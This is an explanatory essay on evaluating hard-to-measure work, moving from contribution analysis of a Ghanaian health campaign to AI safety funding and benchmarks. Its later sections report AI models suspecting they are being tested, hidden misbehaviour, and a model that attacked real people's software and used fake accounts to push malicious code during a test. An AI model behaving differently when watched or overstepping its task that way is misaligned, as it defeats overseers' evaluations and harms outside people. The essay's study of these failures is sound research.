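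A funder can avoid much of this problem by acting and studying at the same time, as the NGO in Busia did when it treated some schools before others. Someone still has to pay for the surveys, and Ravallion observed at the World Bank that managers have little reason to fund research that mostly helps later projects. Since 2013, GiveWell has directed about $10 million to help state governments in India run deworming days, but it made the mistake of not paying for surveys of how many children were getting the pills beforehand. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) puts the value of the grants at about 8 times its benchmark, with a plausible range of 2 to 16, and says GiveWell now prioritises collecting such data before new programmes begin.

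## Judging a policy campaign without a trial

A national reform usually has no comparison group, so campaigners who lobbied for it can't show directly what their government would have done without them. But influence often leaves traces that an evaluator can look for, such as a phrase copied from a report or a minister's change of mind after a meeting.

Theory-based evaluation judges a programme by testing each step in the causal story that links it to an outcome. Suppose campaigners say their report alarmed voters, whose complaints then changed a minister's mind. An evaluator would check whether voters had heard of the report, whether they complained, and whether the minister changed her mind afterwards because of the complaints. Befani (2021) explains in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes* that such evaluations usually aim to explain an outcome rather than measure a programme's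 net effect. Two common versions are contribution analysis, used to organise the whole inquiry, and process tracing, used to assess individual pieces of evidence.

### A campaign for free health care

The authority that runs Ghana's National Health Insurance Scheme used to claim that the scheme covered two-thirds of the population. In March 2011 Oxfam and several Ghanaian NGOs disputed this in a report, *Achieving a Shared Goal* (2011). Oxfam said in its press release, *Don’t copy Ghana’s health insurance* (2011), that fewer than one Ghanaian in five could be benefiting. The report was part of the Universal Health Care Campaign, which called for free health care for everyone in Ghana, paid for through taxes and other new sources of money. The authority later revised how it counted active members. Gavin Stedman-Bryce evaluated the campaign in January 2013 for Oxfam's *Effectiveness Review*.

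### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, set out six steps for contribution analysis in the 2008 ILAC brief *Contribution Analysis*. The first is to state the causal question. Mayne warns that "To what extent has the programme caused the outcome?" may have no meaningful answer when many things influence a result. He thinks evaluators can more often answer whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference. He also advises them to ask whether a programme of that size could plausibly have made a difference, and to reconsider the evaluation if it could not.

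The evaluator then draws a theory of change, which is the chain of steps from the programme to the outcome, together with the assumptions behind each link. The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) gives a simplified chain for Ghana:

1. Civil society groups coordinate their advocacy for free health care.
2. The public learns about the limits of the current system.
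3. The public demands free health care from the government.
4. Officials increasingly support it because they want public support.
5. The government changes its policies and processes to move towards it.

The fourth step depends on officials expecting health care to affect their popularity. If voters care far more about jobs, this step may fail even if the campaign has informed and persuaded them.

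The third step in Mayne's method is to gather existing evidence on each link, including whether the expected result occurred, whether the assumptions held and what else was happening, and to weigh rival explanations. In Ghana, the groups might have been working together before the campaign, or another movement might have been pressing for the same reforms. The government was also already moving towards free health care. It had introduced it for pregnant women in 2008, three years before the campaign's report, so an evaluator could not credit the campaign with every later expansion.

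Next, the evaluator writes the contribution story, a reasoned account of what the programme added, and marks its weak links. She looks for new evidence on those links, for example by interviewing officials, and revises the story. She may repeat these last steps several times. Mayne allows her to infer a contribution if the theory of change is sound, the programme carried out its activities, the expected chain of results occurred, and she has accounted for other influences.

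Some programmes need much less of this work than others. For a vaccination programme, Mayne says, an evaluator may only need to confirm that staff gave the vaccinations, because earlier programmes have shown that they produce immunity. An evaluator of a campaign can't assume that a well-attended rally leads to a law, so she has to trace the causal chain much further. Establishing the value of policy work takes more effort, even with a method designed for programmes that are hard to test.

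### How much a piece of evidence proves

In process tracing, the evaluator asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. The answers determine which of four tests the evidence provides.

| Test | If the evidence appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly strengthens the claim | Slightly weakens it |
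| Hoop | Slightly strengthens the claim | Nearly rules it out |
| Smoking gun | Nearly confirms the claim | Slightly weakens it |
| Doubly decisive | Nearly confirms the claim | Nearly rules it out |

The Bayesian form of process tracing replaces these categories with probabilities. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a campaign influenced a minister. She finds the campaign's wording in the minister's speech, which she considers 0.8 likely if the campaign mattered and 0.1 likely if it did not. Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

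(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

She then looks for a record of a meeting between the campaigners and the minister's staff. She thinks the chance of such a record is 0.95 if the campaign mattered and 0.5 if it did not, since ministries meet many groups. She finds none, which had a 0.05 chance if the campaign mattered and a 0.5 chance if it did not. The odds that the campaign mattered therefore fall by a factor of ten, from 8:1 to 0.8:1. Her confidence is now 44 per cent, slightly less than when she started. Finding the record would have raised it only from 89 to 94 per cent.

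This calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose instead that two officials credit the campaign, and that each statement has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Counting both statements gives a probability of 98 per cent that the claim is true. But if the second official is only repeating the first, the probability should stay at the 89 per cent that one statement gives.

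Befani recommends the formula partly because people tend to react too weakly to evidence. In a well-known experiment, participants drew 12 balls from one of two bags, replacing each ball after drawing it. One bag was 70 per cent red and the other 30 per cent red. Participants who drew eight red balls and four blue ones put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at 0.7 on average, when it was 0.97. The formula prevents this mistake, but it can't correct poor estimates of the probabilities entered into it. Those participants knew what was in each bag, whereas an evaluator has to estimate the probabilities herself.

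An evaluator can use ranges if exact figures seem artificial. In Befani's scheme, "highly confident" that something would appear means a probability of 0.85 to 0.95, and "reasonably certain" that it would not appear means a probability of only 0.01 to 0.05 that it would. If an evaluator starts at even odds, and is highly confident of seeing some evidence if the claim is true and reasonably certain of not seeing it otherwise, then finding that evidence raises the claim's probability to between 94 and 99 per cent.

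### The verdict in Ghana

In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) used the Ghana campaign to demonstrate "contribution tracing", which applies these Bayesian methods to claims about a programme's contribution. The Centre for Development Impact had earlier sorted some of the evidence by the four tests, without assigning probabilities.

| Claim | Evidence | Test |
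|---|---|---|
| The campaign helped its members plan and work together | They did more advocacy, of more kinds, after the campaign's report came out | Straw in the wind |
| The same claim | There was little coordinated advocacy before the report | Hoop |
| The insurance authority changed how it counted members because of the campaign | Ghana's delegation told a meeting in Geneva that the report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures" | Smoking gun |

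The Centre is reasonably confident in the first claim and highly confident in the second. The authority had initially dismissed the report, so its critics were unlikely to get credit they had not earned.

The strength of the Geneva statement as evidence depends on how often officials credit campaigners out of politeness. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials rarely credit critics in public, so there was only a 20 per cent chance of such a statement even if the report did prompt the revision. Suppose also that an evaluator began with even odds that it did. If the chance of such a statement without any real influence was 1 per cent, she should now be 95 per cent confident; if it was 5 per cent, she should be 80 per cent confident. Without the statement, her confidence would have fallen only to about 45 per cent, because officials often keep quiet about who influenced them.

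Even with 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator has shown only that the campaign changed an official statistic, and reaching its goal of free health care needed several further steps. The statement also credits the report itself, so it is weak evidence for the theory of change, in which public demand moves the government. Confidence in a whole chain falls with each uncertain link. An evaluator who is 90 per cent confident of each of five links, given the ones before it, should be only 59 per cent confident of all five.

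### Bias towards the client's story

The organisation that pays for an evaluation has often paid for the campaign too. Oxfam, for example, helped produce the campaign's report and also published the evaluation. Befani warns that evaluators may favour their client's preferred explanation when they look for, interpret and remember evidence. They might interview the campaign's allies but not the officials who ignored it, or treat a vague compliment as proof of influence.

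An evaluator can reduce this risk by deciding what would count for and against the claim before collecting evidence. The political scientists Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen recommend this in their textbook on process tracing. The Centre for Development Impact, which bases its guide on the textbook, doubts that this is always possible, because evaluators sometimes don't know in advance what to look for.

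An evaluation in Jordan began with the claim that a toolkit for studying cities in crisis had influenced Amman's strategy for coping with such crises. The toolkit came out a month after the strategy, which seemed to rule the claim out. But the evaluators asked more questions and learned that a refugee organisation had used a draft of the toolkit to shape its interview questions. The interviews had informed the organisation's recommendations, which the city had included in its strategy. The evaluators obtained the interview questions and matched them to the draft.

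The revised claim is easier to test than the original and may well be true, but it is much smaller, since the toolkit's direct effect was on some interview questions. An evaluator who revises a claim whenever the evidence goes against it will nearly always end up with one that fits, so the revised claim deserves confidence only if it passes tests on evidence that was not used to revise it.

Befani thinks that the Bayesian method can greatly reduce confirmation bias because evaluators have to state their probabilities, which others can then challenge. This is plausible, but a biased evaluator can still choose probabilities that favour the client. Suppose two evaluators find the campaign's wording in the minister's speech. Both put the probability of finding it at 0.8 if the campaign mattered. If the campaign didn't matter, one puts the probability at 0.1 and the other at 0.4, perhaps because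 the wording was already common in newspapers. Starting from even odds, the first ends up 89 per cent confident that the campaign mattered, and the second 67 per cent.

### How well evaluators use these methods

Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, reviewed 53 publications on the method, 20 by Mayne and 33 by others in evaluation journals. In most of the publications that applied the method, the evaluators called it useful, but many of them were judging their own work. One dissenting article, on UNESCO's prizes, concluded in 2012 that contribution analysis had not yet matured into a rigorous way of evaluating impact. None of the main findings that Nielsen and Lemire list comes from a test in which separate teams evaluated the same programme and compared their verdicts, which would be the most direct way to find out how much the verdict depends on the evaluator.

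The method also takes a lot of work. Nielsen and Lemire quote two practitioners, Delahais and Toulemonde, who could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". Befani expects the Bayesian version to cost about as much as an ordinary case study, though evaluators need time to learn it. Nielsen and Lemire also repeat a colleague's concern that some evaluators use the name "contribution analysis" without applying the method. They propose quality standards, including a requirement to test rival explanations systematically.

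The World Bank had similar problems. It reports that an internal assessment by its evaluation group found that staff used contribution analysis too little or inconsistently. In 2025 the Bank brought experienced practitioners together to agree on good practice, and in 2026 it published *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice*.

The Bank advises evaluators to work out how the change came about before asking what the programme added, which should make it harder to overlook other causes. In Malawi, for example, a funder wanted to know how an environmental group it supported had influenced a national policy. The evaluators followed the policy through an issues paper, a white paper and a draft. They considered a rival review by the United Nations Development Programme as well as the group's own papers. They also found that public consultation had affected the white paper.

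However, the Bank also wants evaluators to keep revising the theory of change as evidence comes in, instead of treating the first version as a hypothesis to test. Revising helps when the first version is naive, but it carries the risk that the Amman case illustrates. Apgar and Aston (2025), in *How do we define and support quality and rigor in Causal Pathways*, make assessing the strength of the evidence a separate stage of the evaluation. An evaluator could use that stage to check the final theory against evidence she had not used to develop it.

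### Contribution and size

A funder cannot learn from any of this how much good a campaign did. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* says the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. Itad's guide to evaluating advocacy, *Tools and Tips* (2021), says contribution analysis does not suit questions about return on investment. Under Switzerland's evaluation guidelines, as the OECD's *Fit for complexity* describes them, evaluators first establish whether decision-makers need to know how much a programme changed something or to know whether and how it plausibly contributed.

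A funder choosing between a campaign and malaria nets needs to know how much the campaign raised the chance of reform. Suppose the reform is worth $100 million, the campaign cost $1 million, and nets produce benefits worth $10 per dollar. The campaign did more good per dollar than the nets only if it raised the chance of reform by more than ten percentage points. An evaluator could be certain that the campaign contributed without knowing whether it raised the chance by two points or by sixty. Similarly, 89 per cent confidence that the campaign contributed does not mean that it deserves 89 per cent of the credit.

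A campaign can contribute to a reform without making much difference. Nielsen and Lemire explain that Mayne drew on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. On this account, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together produce an outcome, but a different set could also have produced it. Suppose a campaign and a sympathetic minister together bring about a law in March, and a court ruling would have forced the government to pass the same law in June. The campaign contributed to the law but gained the public only three months of its benefits. If several of a funder's grantees contributed to the same reform, a funder who credits each with the whole reform will also count its benefits several times.

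Giel Ton, Mayne and others have tried to narrow this gap with "contribution scores", which rank the importance of different causes. They think evaluators can sometimes also estimate the size of a contribution. A ranking doesn't give a benefit per dollar, but an evaluator may not need an exact figure. If she found that the cabinet was evenly split and that the campaign had changed two ministers' votes, she might say that it raised the chance of reform by 20 to 60 percentage points. On the figures above, any increase in that range would make the campaign more cost-effective than the nets. But the range would rest on her judgement, so the funder should adjust it towards what similar campaigns have achieved.

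### Using the findings for the next grant

These methods do little to correct measurability bias in the grant being evaluated, because the funder has already awarded it. Mayne recommends contribution analysis for programmes already funded on the basis of a theory of change. Every form of process tracing that the Centre for Development Impact describes starts with an outcome that has already occurred. The findings could still influence later grants if they help a funder estimate what a new campaign is likely to achieve.

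For that purpose, evaluators need to include the failures, as the study of USAID's innovation fund did by counting the cost of every project. Suppose a funder backs 20 campaigns at $1 million each, two end in reform, and evaluators are 90 per cent confident that each of the two was decisive. The funder has spent $20 million for an expected 1.8 reforms, or about $11 million each, whereas counting only the two successful campaigns would give about $1 million. Contribution analysis can also help explain the 18 failures, since an evaluator can check whether the early steps towards reform happened even if the last one didn't.

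A large enough record of this kind would help with calculations like Halstead and Hillebrandt's model of a think tank, which depended mainly on a guess about how often such work succeeds. Funders would need a way to combine many evaluations, but existing guidance offers little help. For example, the UK Evaluation Society's *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) gives eight criteria for judging evidence about a single case but does not cover evidence across a portfolio.

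Aid officials might also find it easier to defend slow policy work if they could show auditors which links in the causal chain had held. But renewing grants based on meetings or press mentions would draw campaigners' effort away from reform, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Nielsen and Lemire's list of main findings includes no evidence that funders gave more to policy work after using contribution analysis. So far, evaluators have mainly used the method to document work that funders had already decided to support.

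Funders who already make policy grants could test how well their staff forecast success. Before each grant, staff would write down the steps they expected to lead from the grant to its intended effect, and the chance that each would happen if the earlier ones did. An outside evaluator would later check every grant, including the failures. If staff gave each of five steps a 0.6 chance, they should expect about four successes from 50 grants. If none succeeded, their forecasts were probably too optimistic, and they could revise the estimates for the steps that failed most often.

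## AI safety funding and benchmarks

AI safety is research and policy aimed at stopping advanced AI from causing serious harm. Alignment is the part that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The funder of a policy campaign can eventually check whether the law passed, but funders of AI safety research may not find out in time whether it worked, because much of it concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet.

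A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. One might contain 500 harmful requests and score each model by the share it refuses. An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, with or without a single score. Researchers can often finish either within a grant of a year or two. A mathematical account of why some training method would keep a far more capable system honest could take much longer, and nobody can yet test it on such a system. Critics say researchers and funders have shifted towards work they can score.

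### The streetlight charge

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most people in the field choose easy problems over problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if the sensors people use to check on it are unreliable. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a weaker judge find the truth. He produces some toy results, feels encouraged and carries on. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can't easily tell whether it makes anyone safer.

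This kind of selection can be very strong. Suppose 100 researchers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year funders renew only those with results. If 20 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second have results in any given year, about one of the first group and 34 of the second will still have funding after three years. This happens even though the funders select for results and have no preference for easy problems. A funder committed to hits-based giving would have to renew some researchers without results.

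Wentworth also thinks researchers turn away from hard problems. Carol, another of his imaginary newcomers, notices the hard part of a problem, doesn't see how to begin, and goes back to something easier. She then justifies this, for example by saying that the easier version will still be useful. Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs, which brings in students who lack the technical background to make progress. He would rather recruit people with the skills of a postdoctoral physicist.

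The flinching claim is hard to test because Wentworth expects anyone who rejects it to be rationalising. He also assumes that most of the field is searching under the streetlight, and leaves the argument for that to other essays. He accepts that under his selection model the easy problems could be the right ones. His essay is therefore more an explanation of the drift than evidence for it.

### Replies from experimenters

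One reply is that the solutions probably do lie in work whose results can be measured. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, has come from experiments and intuition rather than sophisticated theory, and predicts the same for alignment. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but past progress was mostly in making systems more capable, where researchers could see at once whether a change had worked.

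Experiments can also uncover the hard part of a problem. Geoffrey Irving, a co-founder of the alignment organisation Resolution, described an example to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes tested debate using people in place of AI systems. Two debaters argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know it. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules before reaching one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Irving says theorists can easily describe this obstacle mathematically but still have no good solution. Work like Bob's therefore found one of the problems that work like Alice's now has to solve.

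Supporters of evaluations argue that a test showing that a model can carry out a cyberattack may persuade a company or government to pay for safeguards, even though the test itself does not make the model safer. If this is the main benefit of evaluations, their most important effect is political and hard to measure, although their results are measurable. A funder who chose evaluations for their likely influence on policy would therefore not be considering only assessable effects, even if every grant produced a set of scores.

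### Where the grants went

The table divides some large pools of money into scored work (benchmarks, model evaluations and experiments) and everything else (theory, governance and training people).

| Funding | Amount | Share for scored work |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical grants listed for 2024 | $28 million | At least 68% |
| AI Safety Fund, 2024 and 2025 | $9.2 million | Most |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | All, by one classification |
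| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | Not published |
| Coefficient Giving, four large grants announced in 2026 | $308 million | About 45% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | $63 million | Not published |

The first row contains the strongest evidence of a bias towards near-term, measurable work. According to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, evaluations and benchmarks received 68 per cent of the technical safety money that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had listed for 2024. Spending on all other technical work fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives a similar 2024 figure of about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight.

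The analyst sorted most of the grants by name alone, with two months of the year left and before Open Philanthropy had listed everything it had approved. The 68 per cent also depends on what counts as the total. *A genealogy of AI safety* quotes the funder's own figure of about $50 million for technical safety in 2024. Coefficient Giving has since said that it committed $168 million that year to technical safety, security and building the field. The $19 million for evaluations is 38 per cent of the $50 million and 11 per cent of the $168 million, though both shares would be higher if some of the unlisted grants were for evaluations.

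Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. That call was a deliberate choice to fund one kind of work, unlike the gradual selection of researchers with results that Wentworth describes. Open Philanthropy later argued for funding better tests because evaluations of AI capabilities were not on track for the role people expected them to play. The choice could still have been biased, but a critic would need to show that a call for theory would have done more good.

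The AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, also leans towards scored work. The projects in the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include monitors for scheming AI agents, automated tests of biological risks and new benchmarks. The genealogy counts Schmidt Sciences' whole $10 million as research on the science of evaluations. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Schmidt Sciences ran three funding calls in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and safety among multiple AI agents. It had not announced the recipients by November.

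### The turn towards theory

Other funders have set out to support what the field neglects. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, leads the Alignment Project, which is funded by governments, companies and foundations. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI says it deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first grants, which average about £450,000. Grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and physicists at Stanford who are trying to make training results more predictable. In Canada, four related grants support projects that use fields such as game theory, statistics and physics (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

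The project's selection criteria and payment terms may still favour work with visible results. AISI judged proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the project pays grantees monthly in arrears, provided they report on milestones. A theorist can set "write up why this approach fails" as a milestone, so the reporting requirement need not exclude hard problems, but Alice might have found it uncomfortable.

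The programme may also have been a one-off. The UK government promised a second round in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project's website, *The Alignment Project*, now says that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Coefficient Giving put much more money into theory. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and building the field, up from $351 million in 2025, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), which names four of the larger grants.

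| Recipient | Amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Theory, combined with experiments |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Experiments on deceptive models and how to control them |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Benchmarks and data on AI progress |
| A new institute for mathematicians | $10 million | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

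Theory gets 55 per cent of this money if Resolution and the institute count as theory, though Resolution will spend some of its grant on experiments. Coefficient Giving picked these grants to illustrate its ambitions, so they are not a fair sample of the billion dollars.

The terms of the grants are better evidence about how the funder decides. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of Resolution's grant is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, not on research results. Coefficient Giving made that decision six weeks after the first conversation, and it approved the mathematicians' institute 12 days after first discussing it. Neither recipient had results of its own to measure, so the funder must have relied largely on the founders' records and plans. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, holds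 a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and Irving was AISI's chief scientist. A lesser-known theorist with an equally good idea may find it harder to get money so quickly.

Wentworth might not accept that all of this is a correction. Irving is known for his work on debate, the topic Wentworth gave to Bob, and Resolution plans to develop it. Whether work is theoretical or experimental is therefore only a rough guide to whether it addresses a problem Wentworth would call a bottleneck.

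### What the totals hide

The genealogy covers the longest period. Foundational and strategic work fell from 67 per cent of its recorded events (such as new organisations and important papers) between 2005 and 2013 to 6 per cent from 2024 to mid-2026. That is about six of nine events in the first nine years and about five of 82 in the last two and a half. The fall is weaker evidence of drift than the percentages suggest, because by this count experimental and policy work grew while theory did not shrink. The counts also partly reflect how thoroughly the dataset covers recent years.

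The dataset's figures for money are just as hard to interpret. Of $764 million in itemised grants, $326 million went to building the field, which includes training people and starting organisations, and $97 million went to evaluations. Four government bodies account for $76 million of the evaluations total, which generally includes their whole stated budgets. One is Canada's AI safety institute, whose research programme funded the four grants that Brooks describes. The dataset puts Britain's original £100 million AI taskforce under building the field, although its successor, AISI, tests new models before their release. It also records only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, compared with $19 million in the 2024 analysis.

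The large total spent on field-building is evidence against the simple claim that assessing only measurable effects favours near-term work, because the value of training a researcher may not appear for many years. Governance received $18 million in 2023, compared with $25 million for technical safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, favours proposals such as liability laws and off-switches for AI, which no benchmark can score. Training programmes can count how many people enrolled or found jobs, but a funder who renewed them on those numbers could repeat USAID's mistake of counting who attended.

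A lot of the money cannot be sorted by type of work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes broad support for an organisation that does research and builds the field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* uses grantees' websites to sort the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees by cause, but does not separate theory from experiments. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million in 2026, but the foundation has not published a list of its AI grants.

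Manifund notes that Coefficient Giving's public database omits three of the four grants in the table above. Those three total about $240 million, almost exactly as much as the 75 grants that Coefficient Giving's main AI fund had listed for 2026. An analyst who repeated the 2024 exercise with this database would miss the largest theory grant in the field's history. Grant records also omit research inside AI companies. The launch announcement *Resolution (fka Sequent)* says that most safety research at these companies has narrowed to too few approaches, mostly experimental ones.

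These records do not settle whether AI safety funders are biased towards measurable work. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants are consistent with such a bias, but the large grants of 2026 are much less so. Nobody can reliably calculate the share of funding that goes to measurable work across the whole field, and even that share would not establish bias unless we also knew what funders turned down. The Alignment Project has more than 700 rejected applications, and AISI could have outside experts classify them and compare their promise with that of the projects it chose.

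### People, timelines and progress

Funders might support experiments because more people can do them. Wentworth himself thinks few recruits have the background for the hardest problems, and Resolution's founders say there are too few experienced researchers to start new organisations. But when the Alignment Project asked for work in neglected areas, it received over 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60. Some of the rest were surely weak, and some proposed experiments. The response still suggests that part of the shortage arose because nobody had asked mathematicians and economists to apply.

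Another reason to favour near-term work is that powerful AI may arrive soon. Suppose an experiment takes one year and a theoretical project takes five, and each is useful only if it finishes before AI transforms society. If the experiment has a 90 per cent chance of finishing in time and the theoretical project has a 30 per cent chance, the theoretical project must be at least three times as valuable when finished in time to justify the same funding. Preferring quick work for this reason is legitimate, as is preferring a cancer drug that arrives sooner.

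Short timelines alone can't explain the pattern of grants, though. Coefficient Giving says many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years, yet in 2026 it made its largest theory grant. Resolution's founders also think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years, so they are trying to speed up theory with AI.

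The remaining explanation is that experiments work. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. It began as safety research, and AI companies now use it or similar methods to train commercial chatbots. In the genealogy, the number of papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. This spread doesn't measure how much safer chatbots became, because RLHF also made them far more useful and therefore easier to sell. In 2025 OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a new form of training had cut models' hidden misbehaviour about 30-fold without eliminating it. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether models behave the same way outside the tests.

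### Scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores were highly correlated with capability. A company could therefore improve those scores simply by building a more capable model, and present the result as progress on safety.

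Suppose a new model scores 80 on a truthfulness benchmark where the previous one scored 60. If models this capable usually score 78, safety research accounts for at most two of the 20 points. The new model may still be more truthful, and its users may benefit from all 20 points. But a funder who wants to know what a safety grant added should count only the improvement that better capabilities would not have produced anyway, which Ren and colleagues call differential safety progress.

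Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. A test of whether models use semicolons might be unrelated to capability and also useless for safety. Their method can identify benchmarks that mostly measure capability, but it cannot identify the ones that predict how a model will behave in use. To find those, researchers need to compare test results with behaviour outside the tests, as drug researchers check a surrogate outcome against survival.

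### Models that suspect a test

That comparison has become harder because models often suspect they are being tested. According to the genealogy, Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for this before release, using a method that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The model recognised that it was being tested in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations.

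In December 2026, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The 26 and 96 per cent figures come from different models and methods, so they do not show a rise. Considering the possibility also does not mean that the model believed it, and neither would prove that it behaved differently as a result.

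Even occasional changes in behaviour would make good results less informative. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe model passes her test 95 per cent of the time. An unsafe model passes 30 per cent of the time if it does not suspect a test, and 90 per cent if it does. A grantee could deliver the same score in both cases, but a pass should make the tester 76 per cent confident that the model is safe in the first case and only 51 per cent confident in the second, barely above the 50 per cent she started with.

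Bad test results are still informative. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a developer into approving malicious code. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

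Newer models behaved better in tests of this kind, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. A funder who paid for the training could not tell which from the scores alone. More research on measurement could help funders assess effects that they currently cannot, since methods that read a model's internal activity may detect when it is aware of being tested.

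Better tests of current models may still not predict the behaviour of much stronger ones. Irving recalls that in about 2022 Google DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist statements. When the team also trained it to write poems, it readily wrote racist ones. He fears a similar failure when AI passes human ability, because all the evidence so far comes from weaker systems. He also says current models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy drops sharply, so experiments with them reveal little about debates between systems that could argue for hours. Theorists can describe such debates on paper, though their descriptions may be wrong.

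### AI agents as safety researchers

AI agents can now write code, run experiments and work on mathematics, so they may change which safety research is easy to do. Resolution's founders say automated experiments became feasible as coding agents improved rapidly from late 2025. Agents could strengthen the drift towards measurable work, because an agent trying to improve a benchmark score can test thousands of variations and keep whatever raises it. If the benchmark mostly tracks capability, or the model being studied behaves well only when tested, the agents will appear to make much progress but will do little to improve safety.

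They could also weaken it, because a computer can verify a proof written in a suitable formal language, whereas a reader may need years to find out whether an informal argument about future AI is sound. Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, reports that Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, because models can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. In their launch announcement, the founders cite an AI-generated result that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. If agents can settle hard mathematical questions, Alice might have a result to report by the end of her grant.

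A checked proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In safety research, the most important question is often whether those assumptions describe a real AI system. Resolution's founders hope to prove that certain training methods would work under simplified assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They do not expect to prove that neural networks, the systems behind current AI, are safe. They concede that even a formal proof about a toy model would leave doubts that experiments could reduce. They add that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models are still worse at it than the best human researchers.

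Proof-checking therefore makes one part of a theoretical project assessable, but the project's relevance remains a matter of judgement. Funders who rewarded checked theorems could create a new streetlight effect within theory, drawing people towards problems that are easy to state formally. Alice's problem might still be passed over, since much of the difficulty is in defining precisely what it would mean for a system to report what it knows.

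How much a kind of research gains from automation depends on how much of its work agents do well. Suppose, with invented figures, that proving theorems takes 60 per cent of the time in a theoretical project and choosing definitions takes the rest, while running and scoring tests takes 90 per cent of the time in an experimental project. If agents do the proving and the testing ten times as fast and help with nothing else, the theoretical project goes about twice as fast and the experimental one about five times as fast. Experiments then become cheaper relative to theory, and a funder who seeks the lowest cost per result will move towards them. Funding would shift towards theory only if agents also became good at choosing definitions, or if funders valued a sound theorem much more than another experiment. Resolution's founders do value theorems that highly, writing that "a proof is worth a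 thousand experiments".

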